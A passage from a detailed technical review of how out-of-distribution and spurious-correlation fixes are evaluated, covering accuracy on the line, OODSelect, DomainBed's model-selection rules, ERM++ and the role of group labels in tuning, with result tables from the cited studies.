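| 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

Machlanski and colleagues compared only s = 1 and s = −1, and a different model was better at each value, as is the case here. In the rows between, the test favours the core feature only after the spurious link has lost half its strength. At s = 0.8 the link is weaker and the model that uses it is slightly worse, but that model is still much better than the other.

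For the fourth step, the researchers examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most had accuracy on the line. They list only a few as well specified. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the team also found that spurious correlations were a concern in CivilComments, a collection of online comments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* similarly contrasts the subtler shifts typical of DomainBed with Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, where the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly. For new benchmarks, Salaudeen and his co-authors recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, presumably because it can abruptly change which patients a hospital scans without changing what the older diseases look like.

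Language benchmarks seem to have a related problem. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, compared question-answering models' scores on shifted datasets with their reliance on previously documented shortcuts. Some of the shifted datasets were a worse guide to that reliance than an ordinary test set, partly because the same shortcuts worked in both the training data and the shifted test data.

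If the third step is right, a benchmark with accuracy on the line fails the requirement, but a benchmark without this pattern doesn't necessarily pass. The wide scatter on Camelyon17, for instance, could come from a spurious feature, unfamiliar stains or chance differences between training runs. Stanford HAI therefore goes too far in describing benchmarks without the pattern as well specified and reliable.

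### OODSelect

Even when accuracy on a whole shifted test set rises with ordinary accuracy, better models can also do worse on some of its images. Suppose three models have ordinary accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. They score 70%, 78% and 86% on daytime pictures, and 50%, 45% and 40% on night pictures. If four-fifths of the test pictures are daytime ones, the overall scores are 66%, 71% and 77%, which rise despite the decline at night.

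Group averages would reveal it, but only if someone had recorded which pictures were taken at night. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such images without any annotations.

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the same training data, and measure each one's ordinary accuracy.
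2. Record which test images each model classifies correctly.
3. Set aside some of the models for validation and others for the final test.
4. Choose the number of images to select, S.
5. Give every test image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and use the weights to calculate each remaining model's accuracy on the selection.
6. Adjust the weights by gradient descent so as to minimise

   correlation(ordinary accuracy, accuracy on the selection) + λ × (S − Σ sⱼ)²

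7. Take the selected images and calculate the correlation again with the models set aside for the final test.

The correlation uses probit-scaled accuracies. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The search uses weights between 0 and 1 because trying every possible set of 1,000 images out of 6,000 is impractical, so it may miss the most strongly reversed subset.

On Terra Incognita, the models were trained on images from three camera sites and tested on a fourth. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.89 over all the test images and −0.77 on 1,000 selected ones. The selected bobcats tended to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while many of the others were centered and photographed in daylight. Salaudeen and colleagues trained models on four public chest X-ray collections to detect whether a scan showed any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth.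 The correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 scans.

The next table lists the largest subset of each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, the researchers' cutoff for a reversal.

| Dataset | What is new in the test | Test examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Groups mentioned | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
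| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | Hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | Photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | Hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | Camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A large reversed subset can contain many images that have nothing to do with the reversal, so the first row doesn't show that better models do worse on 77% of patients. Adding images that every model classifies correctly to a reversed subset hardly changes the correlation, because every model's accuracy shifts in the same way. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose, which could be twenty points or half a point.

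It is also hard to tell what the selected X-rays have in common. A label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs applied to 68% of them, compared with 61% of the whole test set. With so many scans, that difference is statistically significant, but it is too small to explain what sets the subset apart. Salaudeen and colleagues also had AI models describe how the selected images differed from the rest. One description for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", although that dataset consists of images of everyday objects. The researchers don't consider these descriptions reliable.

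### Whether the search would succeed on any data

A search through thousands of images might always find some that the better models happened to get wrong. The main safeguard is to select the images with one set of models and test with another. Accidental errors would differ between the two sets, so the correlation should become positive again with new models, but it stayed negative. When the two sets came from different families of networks, such as one common type of image network for selection and another for testing, the correlation was weaker, though still negative in the example shown. Some of the reversal therefore seems to be specific to a type of network. A rank correlation, which a few unusual models can't dominate, gave similar results.

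The correlation stayed strongly positive on randomly chosen subsets, so a small sample alone doesn't reverse it. On the images that models misclassified most often, the correlation was near zero. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that OODSelect does more than collect difficult or badly labelled images.

That last control is weaker than it looks. If a coyote is mislabelled as a bobcat, better models will recognise the coyote more often and be marked wrong for it, and new models will repeat the pattern. Checking the images that nearly every model gets wrong won't reveal this, because the models' scores on those images vary too little to correlate much with ordinary accuracy.

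Another experiment by the team makes wrong labels a less likely explanation. They tested vision-language models, which learn from pictures with captions, without training them on any of these datasets. On the selected images, the correlation was positive for all the datasets they list, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If wrong labels had caused the reversal, the better vision-language models should have done worse too. The reversal seems to depend on what the other models learned from the training data, as it would if they had learned a shortcut. The researchers caution that this does not prove vision-language models are robust, since both sets of images may be new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

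OODSelect found at least a small reversed subset in every dataset in the table, so a subset's size is more informative than its mere existence. A search that could find a reversed subset in any data would probably not stop at 6% on PACS and reach 77% on X-rays, even if the larger figure is somewhat inflated. Running the same search on new images from the training sites would show how large a subset to expect with no shift. One version of the paper's abstract says that accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of aggregation, but the results better support the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings, which says that it "can be" one.

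### The choice of models

Whether a benchmark has accuracy on the line also depends on which models one compares. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained from different random starting points. For each, they retrained only the last layer, ten times over, and saved a copy after each of ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 classifiers. They trained another 24,000 in batches of 24 with an extra penalty that discouraged the members of a batch from relying on the same features:

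loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ), summed over all pairs in the batch

∇gᵢ shows which features most affect the answer of classifier i, so the product is large when two classifiers respond to the same ones.

For nearly all ten networks, longer training slightly raised ordinary accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. The pattern was much clearer across the 24,000 varied classifiers. The two accuracies rose together up to a point, beyond which shifted accuracy fell. When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, the pattern disappeared. These classifiers had similar ordinary accuracy but widely varying shifted accuracy, so their points formed a vertical line, as in the earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues.

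They make the same criticism of Spawrious, the dataset of generated dog pictures. Lynch and colleagues reported no correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy, but they had tuned every method for ordinary accuracy, and all the methods scored 98–99% on it. With so little variation, no correlation could have appeared. A study that keeps only the models with the highest ordinary accuracy may discard the models that are most accurate under the shift.

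Teney and colleagues found downward patterns on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of scientific abstracts from different periods. They used standard training methods, so the result doesn't depend on the unusual classifiers from the first experiment. But Waterbirds contains a correlation that researchers planted, not a natural one. Teney and colleagues also admit it is hard to estimate how common downward patterns are.

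Three teams have reported different relationships between ordinary and shifted accuracy on Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues found a wide scatter, Teney and colleagues found a decline within single networks, and Salaudeen and colleagues found a positive correlation across 944 models. This weakens the fourth step of the misspecification argument, because accuracy on the line depends partly on the models and how researchers group them. Auditing benchmarks with another set of models might lead to different conclusions.

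### Wrong labels in the training data

Label errors can also reverse the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW with a planted correlation between the region of the world and the label. When they also corrupted labels with a probability of one half, and the networks memorised the wrong labels, models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. The correlation was positive with clean labels. It was also positive, though less clearly, when the researchers stopped training early or used stronger regularisation, so that the networks didn't fit all the wrong labels. On coloured MNIST, the correlation was similarly positive at low rates of label noise and negative at high rates.

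As in the earlier toy problem, networks memorise exceptions, here the wrong labels, by giving weight to irrelevant features. These weights do little harm on similar data but can matter a great deal when the features shift. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers. For an example that the model puts in the positive class, the chance that the shift changes the answer is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k × (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

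Here k is the number of irrelevant features the model uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, σ is the spread of the shift and C is the model's highest score on any example. With C = 5 and τ, M, γ and σ equal to 1, the chance is at least 71% for 10 irrelevant features and 99.6% for 20. The theorem requires that the shift push against the weights on average and that C be at most τγk.

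In the researchers' simulations, larger training sets of the same quality always raised ordinary accuracy. But when the labels were noisy, larger sets lowered shifted accuracy because they contained more wrong labels to memorise.

The networks with clean labels may be the most useful part of this study, because their line sloped upwards even though Sanyal and colleagues had put a spurious correlation in the training data. An upward line therefore doesn't show that the training data are free of spurious correlations. The networks with noisy labels show that one can't attribute a downward line to a spurious feature alone.

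### The case for the original inference

Benchmarks such as WILDS are imperfect samples of the shifts that models encounter in use. If models with higher ordinary accuracy nearly always do better on these benchmarks too, people who use models in hospitals or wildlife surveys have some reason to expect the same pattern, known as accuracy on the line. The misspecification argument concerns what a good test of spurious correlations requires, not how often such shifts occur. If researchers choose benchmarks because the pattern is absent from them, they can't use those benchmarks to show that it is uncommon.

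On one version of this view, which Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues, a correlation that still holds across all of the shifted data isn't spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a correlation can persist and still harm some people. Occupation and gender are correlated almost everywhere, so a recommendation system that relies on this link may score well in every country and still serve women in male-dominated jobs badly. Whether the correlation counts as spurious depends on which of the meanings collected by Bell and Wang one uses, but average accuracy hides the harm either way.

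Experiments also support using every available feature. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models restricted to features that plausibly cause the outcome with models that used all the features, on tasks such as predicting income or voting. The unrestricted models consistently did better on new domains. Machlanski and colleagues object that several of the supposedly causal features had the least stable links to the outcome, which suggests that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified them or that there were hidden causes. But they concede that many of the non-causal features were stable across the domains tested, and that a model that ignored them lost useful information, as a doctor would by ignoring symptoms when diagnosing an illness. Even using unlabelled data from the test domain often failed to improve on well-tuned ERM in a study of ten datasets cited in *Domain Generalization* (2025).

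The inference is therefore reasonable as a forecast of average accuracy under shifts like those in the benchmarks. It is much weaker as an argument against a particular fix, because a method gains no accuracy by giving up a shortcut that still works on the benchmark. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests for a suspected shortcut more directly, in models trained on data from several sources, by varying how strongly the source and the label are correlated in the test data. Over five training runs, worst-group accuracy on ordinary data did not predict worst-group accuracy after the shift, but worst-group accuracy after the shift changed almost linearly with the parameter that sets the shift. Five runs are few, and the test requires knowing the source of each example. With that information, a hospital could use its existing records to estimate how much accuracy a model would lose if the mix of patients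 at each site changed.

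## Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

A fix can appear to work because its inventors trained the comparison model badly, which was a concern with the early results on Waterbirds. Domain generalisation had the same problem on a larger scale. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for it, but had tested them with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Some did not report how they chose the settings. A new method could therefore beat an old one because it used a newer network or a longer search for good settings.

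### DomainBed

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under equal conditions. The first version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* covers nine methods, including ERM, Group DRO and IRM, and seven datasets. Two datasets are Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST, which turns the digits by different angles. The other five are PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita, Office-Home and DomainNet, whose sources (called domains) differ in artistic style, photo collection or camera site.

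For each method and each choice of test domain, the researchers did the following.

1. Hide the test domain, and set aside 20% of the data from every domain for choosing settings.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of any penalty, and train a network with each.
3. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed selection rule, and measure its accuracy on the hidden domain.
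4. Repeat everything three times with new settings, new starting weights and new data splits.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" repeated its entire comparison, including the random hyperparameter search, and trained 45,900 networks across three model-selection rules. Many studies repeat only the final training run, so their results don't show how much a method's performance depends on a lucky choice of hyperparameters.

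ERM beat the best published results on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On PACS, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. But some of the older methods had used a smaller network, ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-50. In a later test, switching to the larger network alone raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, more than its lead over the published results on any of the four datasets. The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because every method used the same network. There, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the selection rules.

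The 2021 conference version raised the number of methods to fourteen and the number of networks to 58,000. The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets in both versions.

| Selection rule | ERM, 2020 | Best other method, 2020 | ERM, 2021 | Best other method, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 66.6 | 67.5 (CORAL) |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 63.2 | 65.0 (CORAL) |
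| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 68.7 | 69.2 (CORAL) |

CORAL and MMD both push a network to produce similar features in every domain. The later version repeats the claim that no method gains more than one point, but its own table shows CORAL 1.8 points ahead of ERM when the researchers leave one domain out. They also report that no gain over ERM was statistically significant, but with only three repetitions, a significance test can easily miss a real difference of a point or two. They recommend using either ERM or CORAL.

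A tie with ERM is also hard to interpret. Many of the methods become ERM when a penalty weight is zero, as IRM does when λ = 0. If the hyperparameter search selects a very small weight, the method will match ERM because the penalty has almost no effect.

### Three ways to choose a model

In most machine learning, researchers choose settings on validation data that resemble the test data. In domain generalisation they have no such data, so every rule for choosing settings must rest on an assumption about the test domain.

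- **Training-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. It assumes that the test images will be similar to these.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains several networks with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and scores each network on the domain it missed. The settings with the best average score win, and the researcher trains a final network with them on all the training domains. The assumption is that the training and test domains are draws from one wider population of domains.
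- **Oracle selection** uses held-out images from the test domain itself. DomainBed limits this to one look per combination of settings, at the end of training, because someone with unlimited access could simply train on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard the rule as a valid way to compare methods.

The choice matters most on Coloured MNIST. DomainBed uses each of its three environments in turn as the test domain:

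| Selection rule | Method | Test, 10% swapped | Test, 20% swapped | Test, 90% swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Training-domain | IRM | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| Leave one out | ERM | 46.0 | 46.6 | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Leave one out | IRM | 49.3 | 49.5 | 10.0 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | ERM | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

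On average, IRM offers no useful gain over ERM under training-domain validation but is nearly 12 points better under oracle selection. Almost all of that difference comes from the environment with 90% of colours swapped. When this is the test domain, the validation images come from the other two environments, where colour predicts the label better than the digit does. Training-domain validation will therefore select a network that relies on colour, even if another of the 20 has learned to ignore it.

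Leaving one domain out does not help here, because colour predicts the label in the same way in both training environments. When the test domain is one of the other two, this rule does harm. Colour then predicts opposite labels in the two training environments, so a network trained on one and scored on the other does much worse than chance. Settings that produce a network close to random guessing score better, which is presumably why the scores in those columns are near 50%.

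The oracle figures show that at least one of IRM's 20 settings gave a network that mostly ignored colour, while the best ERM network scored only 30.0%. But finding that setting required labelled images with the colours reversed. A user who had such images could add them to the training data and would then have little need for IRM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings. Whoever chooses IRM's λ, for example, decides how far to use IRM at all. The way settings are chosen can also rest on assumptions that conflict with the method's own. IRM assumes that the link between colour and label may change, whereas training-domain validation assumes that the test data will look like the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that the inventors of a method specify how to choose its settings, and that anyone who reports oracle results label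 them as such and limit access to the test domain.

### Disagreement over the search

In DomainBed, training-domain validation gave better results than leaving one domain out. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue for the opposite rule, and they think that 20 settings and three repetitions were too few to tune deep networks reliably. (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had tried more than 20 settings and saw no significant improvement.) Their theoretical argument starts from a bound on the average error in new domains. With n training domains and m examples from each, it has the form

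error in new domains ≤ training error + 2R(mn) + 2R(n) + sampling terms

where R(k) measures how easily models of the chosen kind can fit random labels on k examples. For simple linear models, R(k) shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. More images reduce R(mn), but only more domains reduce R(n). A model can therefore overfit to its few training domains even when it has plenty of images, and it needs stronger regularisation than validation on familiar domains would suggest.

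The bound guarantees nothing at the scale of these benchmarks, because the error cannot exceed 1 and, with three training domains and 90% confidence, one of the sampling terms alone is about 2.35. The experiments are better evidence. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on fixed features, which is fast enough to allow a thorough search over a wide range of penalties. With the larger of their two feature extractors, leaving one domain out gave 45.4% accuracy on Terra Incognita, against 38.8% for validation on familiar domains, and 74.3% against 70.6% on PACS. On VLCS the two rules gave nearly the same accuracy.

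The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the first version of DomainBed, leaving one domain out lowered ERM's average accuracy by 3.2 points, but most of that drop came from Coloured MNIST. Over the other six datasets, the drop was only 0.8 points.

### A stronger version of ERM

DomainBed tuned only a few of the choices that go into ordinary training. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) trained for longer, started from a better pretrained network, and averaged the network's weights over the course of training. Once the training length was chosen, it also retrained with the validation images included. None of these steps uses an image's domain to look for invariant features.

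ERM++ raised average accuracy on DomainBed's five datasets of photographs and drawings to 68.9%, from 64.2% with the earlier ERM. The best earlier combination of methods had reached 68.1%. It
 combined MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to the pretrained ones, with SWAD, which averages weights. Together they improved the earlier ERM by about 4 points, while the best combination with ERM++ added only 0.5 points to ERM++ alone.

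This comparison is also uneven, because ERM++'s lead over specialised methods depends on advantages that those methods did not have. It scored 67.6% with the usual pretrained network and 67.7% without retraining on the validation images, both slightly below the earlier record. Weight averaging helped most, adding 3 points, but a form of it had already been published as a domain generalisation method, SWAD, so whether ordinary training beats the specialised methods depends partly on which techniques count as ordinary.

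### Information that leaks into the test

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways information about the test domain can enter a comparison even when nobody uses oracle selection.

When test images resemble those used in pretraining, a method can score well on DomainBed by preserving the pretrained features, without learning anything general from the training domains. DomainBed starts from networks trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and many of its test domains also consist of photographs. Researchers compared training the whole network on the benchmark's data with training only the last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On Office-Home, training only the last layer scored higher (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, the two scored about the same on photographs, but training the whole network scored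 far higher on sketches, which look least like ImageNet (77.1% against 45.9%).

When the researchers pretrained on images without labels, training the whole network did better on Office-Home too (57.3% against 43.4%). They take this as a sign that ImageNet's labels had leaked information about the test domains. They mention that the cause could also be that training the whole network distorts features that were already good. The objection to the benchmark holds in either case.

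The other route is the use of a single test domain. A method's inventors can follow the rules and still choose which range of settings to search after seeing what works on the test domain, and DomainBed allows different settings for each test domain. Yu and colleagues measured how much accuracy oracle selection adds to ordinary selection. On half of NICO++, it added 0.49 points when the settings had to suit one test domain and 0.10 when they had to suit three. On the other half, the gain fell from 1.26 points to 0.72.

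They then tested ten methods with label-free pretraining. On the two largest datasets, they used two test domains at a time. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets, with the rank among the ten methods in brackets.

| Method | ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | ResNet-50, without labels | Vision transformer, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 (1) | 69.0 (1) | 73.8 (1) |
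| CORAL | 70.9 (2) | 67.8 (3) | 71.9 (3) |
| Fishr | 70.2 (3) | 65.4 (8) | 71.8 (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2 (4) | 65.2 (9) | 71.2 (9) |
| ERM | 69.6 (6) | 65.7 (6) | 71.8 (5) |
| RSC | 69.0 (7) | 67.9 (2) | 72.0 (2) |
| IRM | 67.5 (9) | 65.5 (7) | 71.6 (7) |

Fishr and SagNet beat ERM under the old protocol but not under the new one, and RSC moves from seventh place to second. Some of these changes reflect tiny differences in accuracy. With the vision transformer, RSC ranks second but leads ERM by only 0.2 points. Yu and colleagues also searched only 10 settings instead of 20, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance.

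SWAD is the only method that beats ERM, with a lead of 2.0 to 3.3 points in all three columns. But it has no mechanism aimed at spurious features, so its lead shows that it improves accuracy but is little evidence that it reduces reliance on shortcuts.

The same study also suggests that DomainBed's comparisons may have been unfair to some fixes. In the 2021 results, MMD scored 23.4% on DomainNet, compared with 40.9% for ERM. Yu and colleagues found that MMD's training made no progress with DomainBed's range for one of its settings. With a lower range and the new pretraining, MMD matched ERM at 39.3%.

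### Two readings of "nothing beats ERM"

DomainBed's results could mean that the fixes do not work, or that its datasets produce too little of the failure for a working fix to show an advantage. The second interpretation fits the argument of Salaudeen and colleagues that most such benchmarks are misspecified.

The results on Coloured MNIST partly support the second reading. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that it is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain changes how images relate to labels. It is also the only one on which IRM has a large advantage. Under oracle selection in the first version, IRM beats ERM by 11.7 points on Coloured MNIST but averages 1.8 points less than ERM on the other six datasets, and an average over all seven hides both differences.

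However, results on Coloured MNIST suggest that better datasets alone would not be enough. The dataset does produce the failure, yet under training-domain validation all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% when the colours were mostly reversed. On such data, the fixes also need a selection rule that can pick out a good model without using data from the test domain.

The ties occur even though there is room for improvement. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started from a network pretrained on captioned images and compared ERM with training that also used data from the test domain. On Terra Incognita, ERM scored 39.0%, and training that included the test-domain data scored 92.4%.

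Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, offer a mathematical reason why ERM is hard to beat. On the standard image datasets, one classifier can be the best choice in every domain, since a dog is a dog in a photograph or a sketch. If so, pooling the data loses nothing, at least with unlimited data. Pooling does lose something if the best answer depends on the domain, as when two people disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. The researchers prove that the avoidable error of the best pooled classifier lies between

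average of (margin × disagreement) and average of disagreement

where disagreement is 1 if the best classifier that knows about the domain would give a different answer, and 0 otherwise. The margin is the difference in probability between that classifier's first and second choices. Suppose two annotators label equally many sentences and hold opposite views on a fifth of them, each giving their usual answer 90% of the time. A pooled classifier has to side with one of them, so it disagrees with the informed classifier in 10% of all cases. The margin is 0.8, so knowing the annotator would save at least 8 percentage points of error.

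This supports the view that the choice of datasets favours ERM, but it does not show that most of the fixes in DomainBed work. Zhu and colleagues obtain the gain by giving the classifier information about the domain at prediction time. A method that looks for a single rule for all domains would face the same limit as ERM.

DomainBed gives good evidence against claims that a method raises average accuracy on its datasets, but much weaker evidence about whether a method reduces reliance on a spurious feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that their DomainBed result "does not refute prior work", because some methods might overtake ERM with stronger implementations. They also say that no experiment can prove a broad negative claim, and that readers must judge whether the setting is relevant to them.

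### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Papers still often claim that new methods beat plain ERM. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average gain of 2.4% across five benchmarks. ERM++ scored 4.7 points higher than an earlier version of ERM without a new training objective, so a gain like 2.4% over plain ERM does not show that a method would beat a well-tuned version.

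Copying scores from older papers can also exaggerate progress. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists both published and re-run results for Terra Incognita. ERM scored 46.1% in the published table and 49.0% in the new run. IB-ERM, which adds an information bottleneck to ERM, fell from 56.4% to 50.3%, so its apparent lead over ERM shrank from 10.3 points to 1.3. On Office-Home, the re-run IB-ERM scored 1.5 points lower than ERM.

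Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, extended the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with nine methods, used training-domain validation throughout, and concluded that specialised methods offer "only marginal improvements" over ERM. Their tables are more favourable to the methods than this conclusion. The best method, MOOSA, gives the network extra tasks during training, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. It beat ERM by only 1.0 point in judging the sentiment of speech, but by 8.3 points in diagnosing motor faults. Three of the eight specialised methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) beat ERM in all ten averages for training on several domains. Most of the leads are no more than a few points, but such consistency would be unlikely if the methods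 had no effect.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives on phone sensor data and found no alternative that significantly beat ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). In one of the two test settings, several alternatives were significantly worse. ERM++ came closest to beating ERM in that setting, but its gain of 0.8 points could be due to chance. The results also depended on the type of network. ERM++ improved one type by 2.3 points, while most of the declines under other objectives occurred on one other type.

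## How much of the gain comes from group labels

DomainBed gives every method the same information under a given selection rule, but methods tested on Waterbirds and similar datasets receive very different amounts. Even when a method trains without group labels, as Just Train Twice does, part of its score may come from the group labels researchers used to tune it.

### Labels for training and labels for tuning

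Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured the two contributions separately. They compared ERM with six fixes on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they ran 50 random combinations of settings five times each and kept the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They then repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data, averaged over the four datasets.

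| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned with group labels | Tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Every method lost between 10 and 24 points when the validation data had no group labels. Just Train Twice was 0.6 points better than ERM when both had validation data with group labels, and 3.5 points worse when neither did.

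Group DRO with all the group labels scored 22.6 points higher than ERM with none. Giving ERM the validation labels adds 15.6 points, and then switching to Group DRO adds the other 7.0. In the opposite order, Group DRO adds 7.7 points and the validation labels add 14.9. Either way, about two-thirds of the gain comes from labels used only for tuning. Using group labels in training seems to help much less. Class reweighting and group reweighting differ only in which labels they use for balancing, and with group-labelled validation data, group reweighting was 2.2 points better.

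Group DRO's lead over group subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and no other method exceeded 69.6%. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, because the negation words that models use as a shortcut appear in only 7% of the training pairs. Subsampling to the size of the smallest group keeps about 9,100 of 206,000 pairs, whereas Group DRO can give a small group more weight without discarding any pairs. Bell and colleagues judged MultiNLI invalid as a test of spurious correlations, so this result is weak evidence of how well Group DRO removes a shortcut.

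A method described as needing no group labels usually needs none for training, but tuning it can still require many. In the versions of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used for SubpopBench, the validation set has 1,199 images for Waterbirds, a quarter of the size of the training set, and 82,462 sentence pairs for MultiNLI, 40% of the size of the training set. Labelling the MultiNLI pairs takes almost no effort because a program can search for the negation words, but a person has to look at the Waterbirds images.

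Methods that train without group labels can also need more tuning. The five best combinations of settings for class reweighting on CivilComments had worst-group accuracies ranging from 52.6% to 68.3%. The five best for group reweighting ranged from 71.4% to 72.0%, so a researcher who tried far fewer than 50 combinations would probably still have found a good one.

### Tuning without group labels

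Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for worst-group accuracy because a small group hardly affects it. Yang and colleagues looked for a better substitute by training more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, including medical images and clinical notes. On six of the datasets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training against an oracle that always picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the oracle's on average. The gap was only 1.8 points when they stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on the class the model does worst on and requires no group labels.

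Worst-class accuracy works when the worst group makes up much of a class or belongs to a class that the model classifies poorly overall. In CelebA, for example, the worst group is usually blond men, and only 15% of the training pictures show blond people. But worst-class accuracy can fail completely to reveal a shortcut. On validation data with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, a model that used only the background would have a worst-class accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

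Yang and colleagues identify a spurious correlation in only two of the six datasets, CelebA and MetaShift. The worst-class rule had its largest loss, 5.0 points, on CelebA. On MetaShift it lost 1.5 points, but using overall accuracy instead lost only 1.9. The evidence for the rule is therefore good for class imbalance but rather weak for spurious correlations.

The same team tested the fixes without group labels in either training or validation. Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM and 60.1% for Just Train Twice. CVaR DRO (57.8%) and Learning from Failure (52.9%) did worse than ERM. Methods that balanced the classes did better than ERM, with 64.3% for resampling and 66.1% for retraining only the last layer (CRT).

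Those gains are very uneven. CheXpert and CelebA, which have a large class imbalance, account for more than 90% of resampling's total gain, while the gain on Waterbirds was only 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues also balanced the last layer and the earlier layers separately. Balancing the last layer added 8.1 points on datasets dominated by a spurious correlation and 11.9 on those dominated by class imbalance, but nothing where the main problem was an attribute that was rare or missing in training. Balancing the earlier layers never added more than 1.1 points.

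Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, also requires no group labels. One form, Mixup, blends pairs of images. In SubpopBench, Mixup raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 77.5%, but lowered it by 5.0 points on NICO++ and 4.3 points on CheXpert. Its average was within 0.1 points of ERM's.

A fair comparison on Waterbirds also has to account for augmentation. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 80.1%, depending on whether they used augmentation and whether they stopped training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. Earlier papers had reported 60.0% for ERM and 86.7% for Just Train Twice, a gap of 26.7 points. In the new runs, Just Train Twice scored 83.1%, only 3.0 points above the best ERM result.

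All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet. When the researchers started from random weights instead, Just Train Twice scored 15.7%, below ERM's best result of 23.5%, and group balancing reached only 50.6%. Much of what the fixes achieve on Waterbirds thus depends on features the network learned in pretraining.

### More classes and more groups

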